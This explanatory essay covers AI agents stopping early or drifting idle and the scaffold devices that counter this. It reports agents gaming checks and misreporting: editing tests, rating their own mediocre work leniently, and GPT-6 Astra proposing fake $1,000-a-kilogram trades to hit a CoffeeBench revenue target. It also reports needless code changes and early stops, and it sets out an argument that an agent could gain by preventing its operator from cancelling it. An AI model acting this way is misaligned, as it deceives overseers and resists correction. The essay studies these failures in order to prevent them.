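Language models process text in units called tokens and can take only a limited number into account at once. Training may also penalise long or expensive runs. Either the limit or the penalty could teach an agent to stop early. If a training scaffold ended runs that reached the limit, an agent that finished sooner would have scored better, and it might still stop early in a scaffold that lets it continue.

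Some user observations fit this account. Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached its context limit. Opus 4.6 did this less with a million-token context window, but it also stopped unreasonably early when most of the window was unused. A penalty on length could explain both patterns, while a reaction to running low on context could explain only the stops near the limit.

The Vending-Bench results are evidence against the idea that agents stopped selling because their memory was full. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history first reached that limit, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before reaching it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the history reached the limit and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson doubled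 its limit.

Developers also train models not to get stuck in endless loops. An agent might then treat any long stretch without progress as a loop and end it by declaring the work finished. This explanation fits the reports that agents often stop after making little progress for a while. It doesn't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 kept waiting day after day, because that waiting was itself a loop, and training against loops should have helped the agent break out of it.

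An agent may stop early without any special motive. During a long task it decides many times whether it has finished, and one mistaken "yes" is enough to end the run early. If it has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly stopping at each decision, the chance that it stops early within 50 decisions is 64 per cent. If it wrongly continues after finishing, it only does a little extra work, which people may not notice. But this doesn't explain why agents stop after confirming that they haven't finished.

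### Accumulated errors and lack of ability

Small errors also add up. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. If errors came at a constant rate, success would fall by the same proportion with every added step. But Wang and colleagues found that success often held up fairly well at first, then collapsed once a task had more than a few parts. This doesn't rule out a constant error rate, because each added part can bring a different number of steps, but it suggests that mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

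The closed vending businesses fit this explanation well, because one misread delivery date led to a long series of worse decisions. The explanation could also apply to idle drift. A roaster that had paid too much for its beans, or had lost its customers, might have had little left to do but wait. The idle days would then have resulted from earlier bad trades, and the agent's reasons for waiting might have been sound.

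The least likely explanation for Claude Haiku 4.5's drift is that it couldn't do the individual tasks, since it had already bought, roasted and sold coffee for weeks. It may still have been unable to keep track of a business over 90 days, especially with little or no reasoning before each choice. An agent in that position may take whatever next step looks best, like the greedy agents described earlier, and on a quiet morning that may be waiting.

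In the marshmallow experiment, the agents' own explanations changed from craving to cost-benefit arguments as the run went on, so asking an idle agent why it is waiting is unlikely to settle the matter. A researcher could learn more by copying a run at the point where the drift has set in, changing one thing and letting the agent continue:

| Change to the copied run | Explanation it would support if the agent starts trading again |
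|---|---|
| Replace the records of idle days with records of trading, keeping the firm's position the same | Imitation |
| Tell the agent that it has ample tokens left | Concern about its budget |
| Restore the firm's cash, stock and customers | Accumulated error |
| Allow more reasoning before each action | Too little deliberation |

The researcher would also need unchanged copies for comparison, because Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes acted even after the drift began. More than one change might work, because the firm's troubles could cause the first idle days and imitation could then prolong them.

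## Commitment devices in agent scaffolds

A developer can often reduce delay without knowing exactly what causes it. The scaffold determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and when a run ends, so a developer can use it to limit the model's chances to postpone or drop a task. Such a scaffold is a commitment device, the economists' term for an arrangement made in advance to remove, penalise or pre-empt a later choice. The ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast removed his choice to go to the Sirens, a withdrawal fee on a savings account penalises taking money out, and an automatic payment goes through before anyone decides whether to send it.

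People usually have to choose commitment devices for themselves, and those who don't expect to procrastinate see no need for them. A developer can impose a commitment device on an agent, so the device can help even a naive agent that wrongly expects to follow its plan.

### Deadlines and budgets

A deadline of day 10 makes it possible to tell from the database agent's log that it has failed, which is impossible when the goal is only to migrate eventually. A deadline also lets a sophisticated agent reason backward from the last day. Deadlines for parts of the task can help a present-biased agent, because it can no longer leave all the work until the end. If several agents share the job, one of them has to be made responsible for meeting the deadline, or each may still wait for another.

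Coding agents often work under a budget instead. In April 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gained a goal command that keeps it working towards one objective over many turns, each of which ends when the model hands back control. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026), the scaffold shows the model the time and tokens it has used and has left. When the budget runs out, the scaffold prompts the model to wrap up. Vaughan's *Codex CLI /goal* (2026) describes this limit as a soft stop.

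Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar command. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its progress against the clause, and another model judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached the limit.

A budget can end a run before the work is done. With 20 turns, the database agent can run 20 tests and stop without starting the migration. To prevent this, the developer could attach a default action to the deadline, so that the scaffold starts the migration on day 3 unless a test has failed. The agent would then have to act to delay the migration rather than to start it.

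There is little direct evidence that limits reduce delay. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* explains how to set up a long run but reports no measurements. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers, using reinforcement learning in stages with increasingly long time limits. Its average score rose from 55.9 to 62.6, but the baseline was the same model before this training, so the gain may come from the extra training rather than the limits.

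A limit can also make an agent stop too soon. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it neared its context limit, a behaviour that some developers call "context anxiety". An agent that can see its remaining token budget might do the same.

### Plans the model can reread

An agent that replans every morning needs some record of what it decided before and why. In November 2025, Anthropic described a scaffold that keeps this record in files. According to ZenML, a company that collects case studies of AI systems, it works in two stages:

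1. On the first run, an initialiser agent turns the request into a list of features and sets up a progress file and a version history.
2. In each later session, a coding agent adds to the work and leaves the code in a clean state for the next one.

Each feature on the list has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. An agent that finds 60 of 200 features unfinished can therefore see that the project isn't complete, even if the last agent's notes were optimistic. At the AI Engineer conference (2026), Anthropic staff said they store the list in JSON, a structured data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it.

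The database agent's file could contain the plan to migrate on day 3 and the reasons for it. The model would read the file before choosing, but could still depart from the plan.

If the plan is in a file, the scaffold can also clear the model's context. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described how a scaffold can end one agent's session and start a fresh agent with a structured handoff of the work so far and the next steps. This differs from compaction, in which the scaffold summarises the conversation and the same agent continues. Sonnet 4.5 still stopped early with compaction alone, so the engineer relied on context resets.

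Clearing an agent's history should also help when the agent stays idle because it is repeating the idle days recorded there. Arike and colleagues found that clearing the history stopped an agent's drift from rising with the length of the earlier phase. However, the notes passed to the agent after the reset have to contain the plan, not just a summary of the previous day's tests.

Anthropic's later design keeps a full log of events outside the model's context, and the model can reread any part of it. The database agent could use such a log to check how often it had predicted it would migrate the next day, even after the scaffold had removed those predictions from its context.

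### Tests the agent can't change

An agent that decides when its own task is complete can make the tests easier instead of finishing the work. Anthropic's 2025 scaffold included an instruction that editing tests was "unacceptable", according to ZenML. An agent could ignore that instruction, but a developer can enforce it by storing the tests where the agent has no write permission and having the scaffold run them.

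Xu and Wu (2026) took a similar precaution in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. After each run, they restored the project's original tests before scoring it, so an agent couldn't pass by altering them. Codex had rewritten working code in 20 runs, and the original tests failed in 17 of these. The experiment doesn't show whether agents finish more work when they know they can't change the tests.

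A protected test catches only the failures it checks for. If the test for the database migration only counts the rows in each table, it will pass even if every accented letter has disappeared. A better model for a migration, from OpenAI, requires the new system to pass its tests and the old one to remain available as a fallback.

### Returning the agent to work

A scaffold can also intervene at the moment an agent tries to stop. Claude Code's goal command does this as follows:

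1. The operator states a condition, such as "all 2,000 tables pass the migration test".
2. After each turn, the scaffold sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model.
3. That model judges the condition met, not yet met or impossible, and gives a reason.
4. If the condition is not yet met, the agent starts another turn with the reason as guidance. Otherwise the goal ends.

This resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment, except that a separate model decides whether to continue. In Codex, the working agent decides this itself. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the goal's text is both the starting prompt and the standard for completion.

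A separate check could prevent many early stops. If a checker caught nine out of ten wrongful stops, the 64 per cent chance of stopping early in the earlier example would fall to about 10 per cent. This estimate assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's. Claude Code's checker can't run commands or read files, so if the agent wrongly reports that all the tables passed, the checker may accept the report. It could also wrongly judge a difficult goal impossible, which would end the work early.

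Liu and colleagues used a blunter method, banning the tool for ending a task during the early part of a run. They introduced the ban along with four other changes to the scaffold, including a requirement to read the research paper, and didn't report the effect of the ban alone.

None of these checks would stop the database agent from testing. Each time it tried to end a turn, the scaffold would return it to work, and it could run another test. Claude Code pauses the loop if the agent answers several times in a row without using a tool, but running a test uses a tool, so it wouldn't trigger the pause. These checks address abandonment, but preventing deferral also requires a deadline or a sign of daily progress.

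Claude Code has a different safeguard for agents that wait on other work. If a background task holds up the goal for 30 minutes, the scaffold prompts the agent to read the task's output, keep waiting if the task is progressing, and fix or stop it if it is stuck. It sends the next reminder an hour later and further ones every two hours. In an idle session, it sends at most three reminders before the operator's next message.

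### Separate reviewers

An engineer at Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is clearly mediocre. To correct for this, they built a scaffold with three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the software one feature at a time, and an evaluator used the running program as a customer would. Before each stage of work, the generator and evaluator agreed on criteria for what would count as done, 27 of them in one stage. If the result fell below a threshold on any measure, the stage failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

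The engineer asked both this scaffold and a single agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, to make a program for designing video games. The single agent produced an attractive program whose games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a game the engineer could play, although a wall blocked the way forward. That version cost more than 20 times as much.

This comparison shows that the whole scaffold can be worth having, but it is weak evidence of how much the reviewer contributed. There was one run of each kind, and the planner had expanded the request to 16 features, far more than the single agent attempted. The logs provide more specific evidence that the reviewer helps. In a later project to build a music program, the reviewer found that the recording button switched on and off without recording any sound, after the generator had passed the program on as ready for review.

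A reviewer can be lenient too. In early runs, the reviewer found real faults but decided they weren't serious and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgements became reasonable. With the more capable Opus 4.6, the engineer moved reviews from after every stage to after the build, and concluded that a reviewer is worth using only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone.

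### Scripts and memos in CoffeeBench

A script makes a choice in advance. Suppose the database agent writes a program on day 1 that runs one test a day for two days, stops if either fails, and otherwise migrates the database on day 3. The model then has nothing to decide on day 3, so present bias, a cyclic preference or a new plan can't interfere. The script is a weaker commitment device if the model can cancel it that morning.

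In the November 2026 edition of CoffeeBench, some models built tools like this for themselves. GPT-6 Astra issued more than half of its trading commands from a Python script. The script read the state of the business and accepted offers above a minimum price, such as $14.50 a kilogram for ordinary roasted coffee. It then paid the invoices that were due and offered unsold stock for sale.

Claude Opus 5.5 kept a memo and used a tenth of its commands to update it. The memo contained a list of debts by date, a forecast of the firm's cash and a to-do list for the next day. On day 14, the model forecast that the firm's cash would fall to about $550 on day 19, and wrote itself a rule to pay invoices on their due dates, not earlier.

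It is tempting to credit these tools for the models' profits. Astra earned $14,369 on average, second only to Claude Sonnet 5.5's $15,925, and Sonnet also wrote helper scripts. Opus came third with $5,577. But the results don't establish that the tools were responsible, for several reasons:

- The models chose their own tools, and a model capable of writing a good trading script may also be better at trading. Sonnet's offers to suppliers averaged 15 per cent below the asking price, compared with 2 to 9 per cent for the others, and a script isn't needed for that.
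- At low reasoning effort, the scripts disappeared and Astra's profit fell to $4,538. The model was also reasoning less, so we can't separate the two effects.
- Claude Haiku 5.5 earned $5,040 without scripts or a memo, nearly as much as Opus.
- Opus earned $12,194 on average in a different scaffold, with large differences between runs. There were only three runs per model in each scaffold.

Sugiura and colleagues could test the tools directly by running the same model at the same effort and preventing it from saving files in half the runs.

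Scripts reduce how often a model has to decide. At its highest effort, Astra took 1,071 actions, not counting waits, with 396 model calls, compared with 586 actions and 717 calls at low effort. With fewer calls, a model has fewer chances to reconsider a plan, but also fewer chances to notice that the plan has stopped working.

### Matching the device to the cause

The theory of procrastination suggests the following matches, though few of them have a controlled test behind them:

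| Cause | Device | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Deadline with a default action | The scaffold acts on the date even if waiting has become wise |
| Present bias | Deadlines for parts of the task | The agent loses options it may need |
| Cyclic preferences | Stopping point in a written plan | Someone has to choose the point |
| Trust in later selves or other agents | A named agent and date for each job | The job stalls if that agent fails |
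| Constant replanning | Plan with its reasons, or a script | Either can outlive its reasons |
| Imitation of idle days | Context reset with a handoff | Extra tokens and lost information |
| Stopping too early | Protected tests and a check on stopping | Needless work, or work aimed at the test |
| Lenient judgement of its own work | Separate reviewer | Much greater expense |

### When there is nothing to do

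Pressure to act can produce work that nobody needs. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) measured this with FixedBench, a set of 200 real bug reports for which they had already installed the correct fix. Agents could add tests or documentation but should have left the program alone. Five models changed the code anyway in 35 to 65 per cent of cases.

In many runs, the agent never tried to reproduce the bug. In others, it found that the bug was gone and edited the code regardless. For two of the models, Gloaguen and colleagues varied the instructions and recorded how often the agent made a needless change:

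| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling the agents to check first didn't help unless the instructions also made clear that doing nothing could be a success. Gloaguen and colleagues tested more reasoning only on GPT-5.4 mini, where it made no significant difference. They suspect training is responsible, because most training tasks require a code change.

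The best instruction also made agents more likely to leave broken code alone. In 150 further tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues installed a faulty fix, so the code still needed work. With the bug report alone, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 71 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77 per cent. With permission to do nothing, the rates rose to 81 and 94 per cent. The instruction seems to have made the agents more willing to stop, but not much better at judging when they should.

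FixedBench didn't test scaffolds that return an agent to work, and newer models may do better. But a scaffold that treats every attempt to stop as a failure applies the same kind of pressure as the instruction to edit. One precaution is to state the goal as a result instead of an action. If another team has already moved the data, an agent told to "make sure all 2,000 tables pass the migration test" can finish at once, while one told to "migrate the database" may migrate it again.

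### Rules that outlive their reasons

A written rule keeps an agent from dropping a plan over passing doubts, but the agent may go on following the rule after the reason for it has gone. Xu and Wu gave coding agents 40 small projects in which the instruction file described an outdated convention. For example, the file might tell the agent to report messages with one Python command when all the existing code used another.

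The agents followed the file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned it in only 2 of 80. When Codex rewrote working code, it was trying to make the code match the outdated file.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how models rank what they read. The scaffold presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that commands on a web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, the file's description of the code takes priority over the code itself, even when the description is out of date.

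Adding one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. Every run then passed its tests. But the sentence is a fixed rule, and in all 40 projects the file was out of date and the code was right. If a team had just adopted a new convention and hadn't converted its old code yet, the rule would lead agents to continue the old convention.

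Whole scaffolds can become outdated too. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early, which made the context resets "dead weight". But some users reported that Opus 4.5 stopped just before its context limit, so the problem may have persisted in other settings. The engineer who built the three-agent scaffold recommends retesting its parts with each new model by removing them one at a time. An earlier attempt to cut the scaffold back all at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts mattered.

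### Work aimed at the check

An agent may also learn to satisfy a check without doing the work it is meant to measure. Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters in CoffeeBench a target of $20,000 in revenue over 30 days and told them that only revenue would count. GPT-6 Astra proposed that it and its rival sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each could then record $30,000 of revenue without gaining anything.

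When a second copy of Astra ran the rival firm, the two made such a trade in all three runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro also accepted in all three, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time. Without a target, no tested model traded with its rival.

Two copies of Astra given a target for profit instead of revenue still made inflated trades in all three runs, because the accounts valued the coffee they bought at its inflated price. When the final accounts reduced that value to a realistic level, the copies made inflated trades in only one run. In another test, a single sentence warning of an audit or forbidding fraud ended the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, including selling coffee below cost. This raised revenue but lost money, so the target still led them away from running a profitable business.

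A reviewer's wording can change an agent's work. An engineer at Anthropic found that telling agents the best website designs were "museum quality" made the designs look alike.

### Who can lift the commitment

A commitment that keeps an agent from drifting can also hold it to a mistaken goal. Suppose the company learns on day 2 that it can't legally store its customers' data in the new database. An agent that resists every reason to abandon the migration will then do harm by continuing it. It therefore matters a lot who can release the agent from its commitment.

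Current coding scaffolds give the operator control over the goal. According to Daniel Vaughan, only the user can pause, resume or clear a goal in Codex, or change its budget. gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026) adds that Codex continues by itself only if no message from the user is waiting, and that an interruption pauses the goal. A Claude Code user can also clear or replace a goal.

An agent could instead keep the commitment itself, as a resolute chooser does, whatever scaffold it runs in. Several arguments support this. Operators are often absent during long runs, and a device built into one scaffold is lost when the model moves to another. Operators can also procrastinate, since someone who reads a sensible note each morning proposing one more test may approve the thirtieth as readily as the first. An agent that gives up its goal whenever it reads a message instructing it to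 is also easy to hijack.

The main argument for leaving the power with the operator is that people make mistakes when they set goals and often discover them later. An agent that relies on its own commitment may treat a correction as one more temptation to resist, and may even have a reason to prevent it. Suppose a finished migration is worth 100 points to the agent, a cancelled one is worth nothing, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the operator will cancel. The agent expects 80 points if it leaves the operator free to cancel and 100 if it prevents cancellation.

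Giving the agent 100 points for a cancelled migration would remove its reason to resist cancellation but could give it a reason to seek one. If the migration had only a 60 per cent chance of success, the agent could expect more points from persuading the operator to cancel it. Putting the controls where the agent can't reach them is safer, because stopping it then doesn't depend on its cooperation.

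The two kinds of commitment can also work together. The arguments for an agent that holds its own plan mostly concern its second thoughts and messages from strangers, so they don't require it to resist an operator it can identify. A developer could therefore make the agent keep its plan when it has second thoughts but accept changes through a channel that only the operator controls. The operator could still keep approving delays, but the agent could at least report how many tests it had already run and what the plan had been.

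Xu and Wu's results give this combination some support. The agents followed the project's file despite the contrary code, yet one sentence from the user changed most of their choices. But that sentence came before the work began, and the choices concerned coding conventions. It could be harder for an agent to accept an order to stop when it is halfway through a large task.

Operators can correct only the mistakes they notice, so the agent also has to report its doubts. Claude Code did this in nearly every run, even while following the outdated file. It may be enough to continue and report the conflict afterwards when it concerns a coding convention, but the agent should report first and wait before taking a step that the operator can't undo. If the database agent finds that the new system deletes accented letters, it can keep the goal of migrating, but it should leave the old database in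 place until someone answers.
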